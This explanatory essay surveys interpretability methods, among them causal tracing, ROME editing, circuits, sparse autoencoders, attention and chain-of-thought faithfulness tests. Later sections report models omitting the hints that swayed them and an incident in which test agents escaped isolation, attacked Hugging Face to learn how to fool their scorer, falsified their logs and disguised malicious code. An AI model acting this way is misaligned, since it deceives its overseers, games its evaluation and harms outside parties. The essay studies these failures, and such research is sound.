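A reader can learn little from a single weight, because its effect depends on its input and on what later layers do with the result. Suppose a network has two neurons that each output 1 when the text mentions the Space Needle, and it answers "Seattle" if their sum is at least 1. Silencing either neuron doesn't change the answer, because the other is enough, just as either of two rules was enough to flag the 19-year-old defendant. A reader can spot this backup in a network with two neurons, but not in one with 48 layers.

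### Information that a network holds but may not use

One way to simplify the task is to fit a transparent model, such as a linear probe, to the network's internal values. A researcher collects the hidden states from one layer for many texts and labels each text, say by whether it is about an American landmark. She then fits a linear model that predicts the label from the hidden states. If the probe is accurate, that layer contains information about the label in a form that a linear model can extract.

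A probe may accurately read information from a hidden state even if the network makes no use of that information. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, u and v, which are both 1 for American landmarks and 0 for all others, and the next layer computes 4u + 0v. A probe that reads only v is right every time, but changing v never affects the output, while changing u from 1 to 0 lowers it by 4. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give this gap between what probes detect and what affects behaviour as a reason to prefer causal methods. Joshi and colleagues cite a practical consequence, which is that pushing hidden states in the direction found by a highly accurate probe may not reliably change the model's behaviour.

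The alternative is to set an internal value and measure the output. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a neural network as a structural causal model and define the average causal effect of setting a neuron xᵢ to a value α as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

where y is the output and the baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over all the values α in the neuron's range. If every setting gives the same average output, the effect is zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define this for the neurons that receive the input, but Moraffah and colleagues present it as applying to any neuron. The extension makes sense as long as the later layers are free to respond.

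Suppose a network outputs a × b, where a and b are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 4. The average output is 2 × 2 = 4. Setting a to 3 raises it to 3 × 2 = 6, so the average causal effect is 2. The effect in a single case can be very different. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 4 to the output when b is 4, and nothing when b is 0.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the same function to criticise Integrated Gradients, the method that Expected Gradients extends, because its score for a depends on b. This objection is fair if the aim is to describe the network in general. But explaining one particular output requires knowing what a did in that case, which depends on the value of b.

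### Tracing "Seattle" through the network

Meng and colleagues measured effects for individual facts. For each one, they ran the network three times.

1. In the clean run, the network receives the prompt about the Space Needle, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the network can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
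3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but set one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. Everything after it then runs as usual.

Let P be the probability of "Seattle" in each run. The two quantities of interest are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted)

The hidden state is a mediator between the subject of the sentence and the answer. Its indirect effect is the increase in the answer's probability when the state is restored to its clean-run value during the corrupted run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised the corrupted-run probability to 40%, the indirect effect of that state would be 39.9 percentage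 points.

Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 points across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. They found the large indirect effects they expected in the last layers at the end of the prompt, just before the network gives its answer, but also a much earlier peak at the last token of the subject's name (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring the hidden state there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

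The researchers also restored a hidden state while freezing the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

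Restoring a state tests whether that state is enough to bring the answer back. To test whether the state is necessary, researchers can leave the prompt intact and damage only that state. The two tests can disagree, for example when information about the Space Needle travels by two routes and either one is enough to produce the answer.

| How the network combines the routes | Restore A in the corrupted run | Damage A in the clean run |
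|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | "Seattle" returns | "Seattle" remains |
| Both routes are necessary | "Seattle" does not return | "Seattle" disappears |

In the first network, tracing would show a large effect for A, and damaging A would show none. In the second, the results would be reversed. Joshi and colleagues endorse an earlier recommendation to run both tests.

### Editing the fact somewhere else

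Meng and colleagues tested their account by trying to rewrite facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that returns a value v when it receives a key k. The key represents the subject, and the value represents what the network recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the tower's key k\* and a value v\* that makes the network answer "Paris". It then replaces W with

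Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes how keys typically vary. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* produces exactly v\*. Among all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that disturbs the other stored values least.

Before an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of test cases. After an edit, it did so in 100% of cases, and in 96% when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before. On average, edits carried over to new wordings best when made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found the early peak. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

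Hase and colleagues checked whether the match also held fact by fact. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, layers 4 to 9. At each of nine layers, they measured how much of the answer's probability tracing restored for each fact, and correlated this share with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers.

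| Used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The high success rate of ROME accounts for part of this result. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so the scores varied too little for tracing to predict much. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases or also affected similar subjects. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

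Tracing results were most closely related to editing success when the goal was to make the network give the correct answer to a corrupted prompt, the input that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Researchers use tracing to look for the states that carry a fact when the network recalls it, and they edit the network at a place where a change can alter the answer. These can be different places because each layer adds to the hidden state. Suppose a simple network has three layers that add points for cities, and its answer is the city with the most points. If layer 2 adds 5 points for Seattle and the other layers add nothing, tracing will find the fact in layer 2. But a researcher can change the answer to Paris by making layer 1 or layer 3 add 10 points for Paris, without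 changing layer 2.

Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, and they note the difficulty that later layers in a real network depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. They cite evidence that rearranging the layers badly damages performance. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact, citing a finding that layers can be swapped with little effect. If they are right, a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

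This affects many other studies, because researchers often check that they have found the right component by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that changing a different component might have had the same effect. They still see some use in tracing, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. Their experiments covered short English prompts and two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, both small by today's standards, so the results might differ for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

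### Many circuits for one behaviour

Recalling a fact involves several components, so much recent work looks for circuits instead of single locations. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, explains that a circuit shows which components affect which, whereas analysing hidden states one at a time doesn't show how components in different layers work together.

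Researchers usually check that removing a circuit damages the behaviour and that running it alone reproduces the behaviour, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. The paper adds that a useful circuit should involve mostly the same parts across examples of a task and be specific to that task. In its experiments on language models, circuits made of whole components, such as MLPs, were consistent across examples, but different tasks used largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. An explanation of "Seattle" may therefore include MLPs that the network also uses for unrelated tasks, or neurons that it hardly uses for the next fact about a city.

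More than one circuit can also pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

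The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An interpretation was valid if the neurons' values matched the steps of one of these computations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 across all the circuits.

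Researchers can start by choosing an algorithm and looking for neurons that correspond to its steps. They then change those neurons' values and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Intervening on the neurons was therefore not enough to single out one explanation.

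Larger networks had more explanations. The median network had 38 valid circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer, and 910,000 with five. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several logical tasks at once lowered the number, up to about four tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs on which a circuit could fail, so networks with richer behaviour may allow fewer explanations relative to their size. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these networks are toys compared with language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why.

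Unlike the scientist in the drug example, these researchers know all the equations, but they lack a reason to single out one simplified description of them as "the" mechanism.

### High explanation scores for random networks

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to read. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to look for more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state x as a sum of directions:

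x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The list of directions d is very long, but nearly all the amounts z are zero for any one token. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept, such as "landmark". There are too many directions to inspect by hand, so a language model reads passages in which a direction is active and describes what they have in common. Researchers then score the description by how well a language model can use it to recognise where the direction is active in other passages.

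Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using an approach similar to the randomisation test for saliency maps. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers, and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models. For the largest model, descriptions scored about as well for the random network as for the trained one. Among the smallest models, the trained network had a clearer advantage. In a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

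A random network can score well because its hidden states still reflect which word went in. A direction may respond only to the word "needle", for example, and it can be correctly described that way. Heap and colleagues found that directions in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The trained networks therefore contained something more abstract, but the scores did not reflect it. A high score shows that the description predicts when a direction is active, but not that the network learned that direction in training or uses it to produce an answer.

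Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. In one version, they set the directions at random, kept them fixed, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. Their comparison covered four common measures of quality.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
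|---|---|---|
| How well the sum matches the hidden states | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Scores for written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single directions predict known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success of targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising because it measures the effect of interventions. An edit can evidently succeed even though the directions behind it are partly arbitrary. But the "partly random" directions were also partly learned. In one version, each direction could move away from its random starting direction as long as its cosine similarity to it stayed at 0.8 or more. It could then reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the starting one, so it may have come to represent something in the network.

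Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check which ones autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, some directions were active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in this data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly those active most often. The fourth recovered 43%.

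### What each method can support

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should expect such results when they do not say exactly what they are trying to measure. They ask researchers to specify the quantity that would answer the question, the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. They apply this to a model that refuses harmful requests. If hidden states at some layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal can be read from that layer. If replacing those states changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the layer affects refusal on the prompts they tested. Neither result shows that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that changing the layer will have the same effect when someone invents a new way to trick the model.

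The table below combines the comparisons that Joshi and colleagues make between methods and claims. The last column refers to Pearl's levels.

| Method | Tempting claim | What the evidence supports | Level of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The network computes with this concept | The concept can be read off from these values | Association |
| Sparse autoencoder | These directions are the network's concepts | A few directions at a time approximate the hidden states well | Association |
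| Written description of a direction | The direction stands for this concept | The description predicts when the direction is active | Association |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is the key mediator of the behaviour | Removing it changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |
| Replacing internal states, as in tracing | This is the mechanism | Changing these states is enough to shift the output on average | Intervention |
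| Steering (adding a direction to the hidden states) | The network has an internal variable for this concept | Adding the direction shifts the behaviour | Intervention |

The paper's columns on claims and evidence are more convincing than the levels it assigns to the claims. Joshi and colleagues place the claims about sparse autoencoders, descriptions and circuits at the counterfactual level. But identifiability, here whether only one set of directions fits, can be a question at any level. They also describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without additional controlled data. That is too strong for a single prompt, because we can remove a state and rerun the network to find out whether it would still have answered "Seattle".

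Researchers need data in which concepts vary separately to settle what a direction represents. If every cheerful text in a collection is about sport, researchers cannot tell from those texts, with any method, whether a direction represents cheerfulness or sport. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same, so nobody can tell them apart without a magnet. They recommend methods with a proof of which concepts can be recovered from which kinds of data. Such a proof helps only if the real data meet its assumptions.

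### Is it enough that a method works?

Pragmatic interpretability, a different school of thought, judges methods by their usefulness. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025, according to Joshi and colleagues' summary, that researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to a goal they care about, and judge their methods by results on those tasks. How well an autoencoder reconstructs hidden states would then matter little. Méloux and colleagues also consider this position. If all 85 XOR circuits predict the output correctly, a person who only wants predictions can use any of them.

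Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of data and edits that stop working when someone rewords the prompt. In their view, researchers can anticipate such failures only if they know which explanations their evidence has ruled out.

The fact-editing experiments give each side some support. ROME changed facts reliably even though the traced location hardly predicted where it would work best, so editing a fact did not require a correct account of where it was stored. But ROME's success also made that account look better supported than it was. A pragmatist can accept this and avoid claims about storage. That is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a fact and can test the wordings that matter, but riskier for a developer who wants to be sure that a model will never reveal dangerous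 information, because no set of test prompts covers everything users might type.

The disagreement narrows when Joshi and colleagues specify how much each task requires. To sort hidden states into two classes, researchers need only a description that lets a linear rule separate the classes. To steer a model, they may need only the right group of related directions. Joshi and colleagues think researchers must identify each direction individually to edit knowledge. But ROME rewrote facts without doing so, which suggests this requirement is too strict, at least for changing one fact at a time.

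## A language model's stated reasons: are they what caused the answer?

Tracing "Seattle" to part of a network takes access to its hidden states and a lot of expertise. Most people read what the model writes instead. Many current language models work through a problem in text before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an account of why the model answered as it did.

In the survey by Moraffah and colleagues, a model is inherently interpretable if it generates explanations while it makes a decision or during its training. This is looser than the definition of a transparent model used so far, which requires that people be able to read how the model computes its output. A rule list meets both definitions. A language model that states reasons with its answer meets the survey's definition but may not meet the stricter one, because the survey's definition does not require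 the stated reasons to match what produced the answer.

### Attention weights

In 2020, the survey's example of such a model was the attention network. The text classifiers of that time turned each word into a hidden state hᵢ, gave it a weight αᵢ, and based their decision on the weighted average

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

where the weights add up to 1. Moraffah and colleagues describe a document classifier whose weights pick out the informative words and sentences. They write that attention networks are widely known for showing which inputs matter most to a decision.

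In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed the idea that attention weights explain a model's predictions. In a range of language tasks, they found that the learned weights often did not correlate with importance scores based on gradients. They also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions.

For example, suppose a classifier represents each word of the review "dull, slow film" by one number: −2 for "dull", −2 for "slow" and 0 for "film". Attention weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 give a weighted average of −2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The first set suggests that the output came mainly from "dull" and the second that it came mainly from "slow", but the output is the same. Setting the weights from outside is an intervention, so the unchanged output is causal evidence that it did not depend on how the classifier divided its attention between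 these two words. Attention can still affect the output, because putting all the weight on "film" would change the average to 0.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a model's answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones to see whether the learned weights contribute anything. The second measures how much the weights vary when the same model starts its training from different random numbers. The third uses frozen attention weights from a trained model as a diagnostic, and the fourth trains a complete model to attend differently. Even when they could reliably find alternative weights, those weights did poorly on the diagnostic. The learned weights therefore seem to contain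 information about the task that the alternatives lack.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) notes a related objection that changing the attention weights without retraining can bias a test. The rest of the network has adapted to the original weights, so its response to very different ones may reveal little about how it normally works. The survey says the dispute is unlikely to end soon. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises being extremely careful when drawing conclusions from attention, but says it can still help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input.

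Someone who sees a weight of 0.9 on "dull" probably expects the score to change if that word is deleted. However, the score would still be −2 if the classifier then moved the weight to "slow". Deleting the word and running the classifier again would show whether the score changes, and the same approach works for written reasoning.

### Is the reasoning a cause, and is it complete?

Written reasoning is more plausibly a real explanation than attention weights are. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The question can therefore affect the answer through the written reasoning. But the question also affects the later tokens directly, so a model can reach its answer without using what it wrote.

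Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the reasoning influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

If inserting a mistake into the model's stated reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning was a cause of the answer, but it may still leave out other causes. Suppose a user remarks that she thinks the answer is C. The model writes a one-sided argument for C that does not mention her remark, and then answers C. Cutting the argument might well change the answer, which would show that the argument was a cause. But the model may have argued for C because of her remark, and a reader who sees only the argument will think that the evidence favoured C.

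### Adding a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues devised a way to detect such omissions. According to Young, they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers on a set of difficult tasks, but their written reasoning did not mention the features.

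Later experiments have turned this into a standard procedure.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

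The first three steps identify a cause by intervention. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so if the model involves no randomness, it would not have given the hinted answer without the hint. The fourth step compares that known cause with the model's written explanation.

A 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. One kind tests for sycophancy by suggesting in the prompt that someone favours a particular answer. The others involve consistency, a visual pattern, metadata, the grader, and information obtained unethically. Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. His 41,832 runs on 498 questions work out to one run without a hint and six with one for each model and question. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs that contained one, or about 29%.

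| Study | Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The developer and the training method predicted these rates better than the number of parameters did. Models mentioned consistency hints (35.5%) and sycophancy hints (53.9%) least often, although Young had expected them to mention hints in metadata and hints about the grader least. Both percentages are averages over models that differ widely.

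A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence internally and then suppress it. But the gap could also arise because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out much of the reasoning. The gap still matters in practice, since many people read only the final answer.

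The two studies may have judged acknowledgement differently, so the table does not show that newer models are more honest than older ones. Young used three automatic methods to judge the same 10,276 cases, and the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. One method may count "The professor's suggestion of C seems plausible" as an acknowledgement, while another may treat it as a passing remark.

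### Objections to the measure

A model may leave a hint out of its stated reasons because the hint mattered very little. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 41% and C 40% without the hint, and the hint raises C to 42%. A model set to return its most probable answer switches from B to C, although the hint raised C's probability by only two points. On another question, the hint might raise C from 5% to 90%. The experiment counts each case as one switch. Researchers could separate such cases by comparing probabilities, or by asking each question many times with and without the hint.

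The size of a hint's effect probably does not explain all the omissions. It may explain some, since no explanation can list every cause, and a person choosing between two close options may also forget what decided the choice. But Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Effect size could explain this gap only if the harmful hints influenced answers far more.

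The procedure also misses some cases in which the hint influenced the model. If a model would have chosen C anyway, adding a hint for C doesn't switch its answer. The hint and the model's knowledge may each have been enough to produce the answer, like the two rules that flagged the 19-year-old defendant. The rate excludes these cases and covers only hints that changed the answer.

Another objection is that a model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing any reasoning, and can follow a hint without working anything out. In a task with many steps, however, the model may need the text to keep track of intermediate results. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that the reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even if it does not mirror the computation exactly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in its *June–August 2025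 progress report* (2025). It used simple methods of monitoring written reasoning to catch models that cheated on its tests, and considers the approach promising for detecting models that reason about complex harmful actions.

Training can weaken this protection. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made the model exploit hints more often, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exploiting a hint is easy, so this result does not refute the argument about difficult tasks. But that argument covers only what the model needs to write down. An agent that plans a complicated action may have to record the steps, but it doesn't have to record what made it choose the action.

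### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

This limitation mattered in a real investigation in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents, which are language models that act through software tools, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

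METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's agents had broken in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Its three investigators, one of them from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

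The best evidence for this is what the agents did. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have stopped there if they wanted only the answer, but they carried on because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, but the expectation was reasonable because, as a reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, points out, ExploitGym's own scoring code penalises such answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for surveillance footage that could expose them.

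METR also used the agents' stated reasons. A language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and labelled every motive it found.

| Motive in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
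| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent gave both reasons, so these counts hardly distinguish the two main explanations. METR's conclusion depends more on the primary motive that the same analysis assigned to each agent. For about 60% of agents, this was understanding or gaining access to the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that it had no time to check these labels in detail and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want records of earlier attempts because they could reveal how those attempts had been scored.

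#### What a causal test would need

An experiment like the hint experiment could test the account. Researchers could restart copies of the agents from just before the originals joined the attack and give half of the copies convincing evidence that the scorer checked only the flag. If those copies lost interest in Hugging Face and the others did not, the expectation about the scorer would have been a cause of the attack. In another test, researchers could remove only the messages from other agents.

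METR could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. A LessWrong commenter complained that METR apparently could not run any ablation experiments, which remove one suspected cause at a time. The evidence about motives is therefore observational, although the agents' behaviour after they had the flag rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation.

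One part of the incident comes closer to an experiment, because the agents did not choose their tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, and METR found that the agents which began to look for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. The agents' own inclinations cannot explain who received one. To estimate the effect of an impossible task, we would need to compare the rates of cheating among agents with and without one, and check that the programs did not differ in other relevant ways. Once the agents could communicate, those with solvable tasks could also learn to cheat from the others, which would make the two groups more alike.

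Of all the causes, the stated reasons are most likely to understate the influence of other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Yet the labels list assignments as a reason for only 25 agents in 100 and helping others for 21. One agent did write, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Young's experiments, sycophancy hints, which also work through someone else's opinion, were among the hints that models acknowledged least. If the agents behaved similarly, more of them followed the group than said so.

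Some causes are very unlikely to appear in the reasoning. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and that this might explain why they accepted assignments. An agent cannot directly observe its training, so it would not normally cite this as a reason. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine this question as well as the motives.

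#### Can anyone still read the reasoning?

Some evidence suggests that the agents' written reasoning can be trusted. They planned openly to deceive the scorer and often noted that they were exceeding their instructions. Many tried to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 96 of them succeeded in small tests, but a search of the transcripts found no evidence that they tried to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning, so the agents had not learned to treat it as something a scorer would read. The reasoning is therefore good evidence of what the agents were planning, which is mainly what monitoring needs, but weaker evidence that they listed every reason.

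Even candid reasoning is useful only if someone can read it. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and the investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, so their account of the agents' reasons depends partly on that model's account. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied but is not confident that it would have noticed.

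### Predicting an intervention before making it

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition than the survey's. They argue that ordinary training rewards good predictions but does nothing to make a model's explanations match its computation. They work at Guide Labs, which trained a language model to meet the stricter definition. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the work on the randomisation test for saliency maps.

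An attribution, in their terms, gives each part of an explanation a score for how much it contributed to the output. They require those scores to predict what will happen when someone changes the model or its input:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the logit of a possible next word, the number the model gives that word before converting all such numbers into probabilities. Δ̂ℓ is the change in ℓ that the attribution predicts, calculated without running the model under the intervention. Δℓ is the change in ℓ when someone then intervenes, and ξ is the largest error allowed.

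The earlier explanations can fail this criterion. If a model's reasoning leaves out a hint, a reader will predict that removing the hint won't change the answer. In the cases that the hint experiment counts, removing it does change the answer, so the explanation fails. A reader will also predict wrongly if they take an attention weight of 0.9 on "dull" to mean that the output depends on that weight.

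Agreement is one of five conditions.

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of interventions, as above.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the kind of intervention in question.
- Interpretation: the description of each variable is accurate.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

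Validity addresses the objection about changing attention weights without retraining. It also explains the company's unusual choice to make its model, Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model learns by filling in masked words, so masking a word to test whether it mattered does not give the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

#### How the model adds up concepts

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. Just before the output layer, it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

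h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is a similar sum for unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each concept adds a definite amount to the logit. Suppose the logit for "Seattle" is 6, with 3 from "landmarks", 1 from "American cities" and 2 from everything else. If we remove the "landmarks" contribution, leave the others unchanged and recompute the output, the logit falls to 3, exactly as the attribution predicts.

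Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and automatically labeled their training texts with them. They trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

They also trained many smaller models, with and without the concept stage, across a thousandfold range of computing power. Adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These results are evidence against the assumption that a readable language model must fall further behind as models grow. However, they all come from the company that built the model, which at 8 billion parameters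 is small by current standards.

#### What exact arithmetic leaves unproved

Exact agreement is weak evidence for the explanation because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to h. If we replaced the direction for "landmarks" with a random one, the remainder would absorb the difference and the sum would still be exact. The prediction about removing that contribution would also be exact, but we would learn nothing about landmarks from it. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder can make the arithmetic correct but useless, so they randomly drop parts of the remainder during training and add penalties that push the model to use the concepts. The explanation's value depends on these measures and on whether the concepts are named accurately.

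Leakage, which affects concept-based image classifiers, can also make a variable's name incomplete even when its score is correct. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender. Its score still predicts the effect of removing the variable, but a reader would wrongly attribute the whole effect to sports.

A study with human raters gives some support to the names. The raters saw words typical of a concept and scored how well various labels fitted them, from 1 to 5. The library's labels averaged 3.98, labels written by other people 3.50, and two sets of deliberately wrong but related labels 2.72 and 2.08. This shows that the library contains concepts people can recognise, but not that each variable inside Steerling-8B responds to its concept and nothing else.

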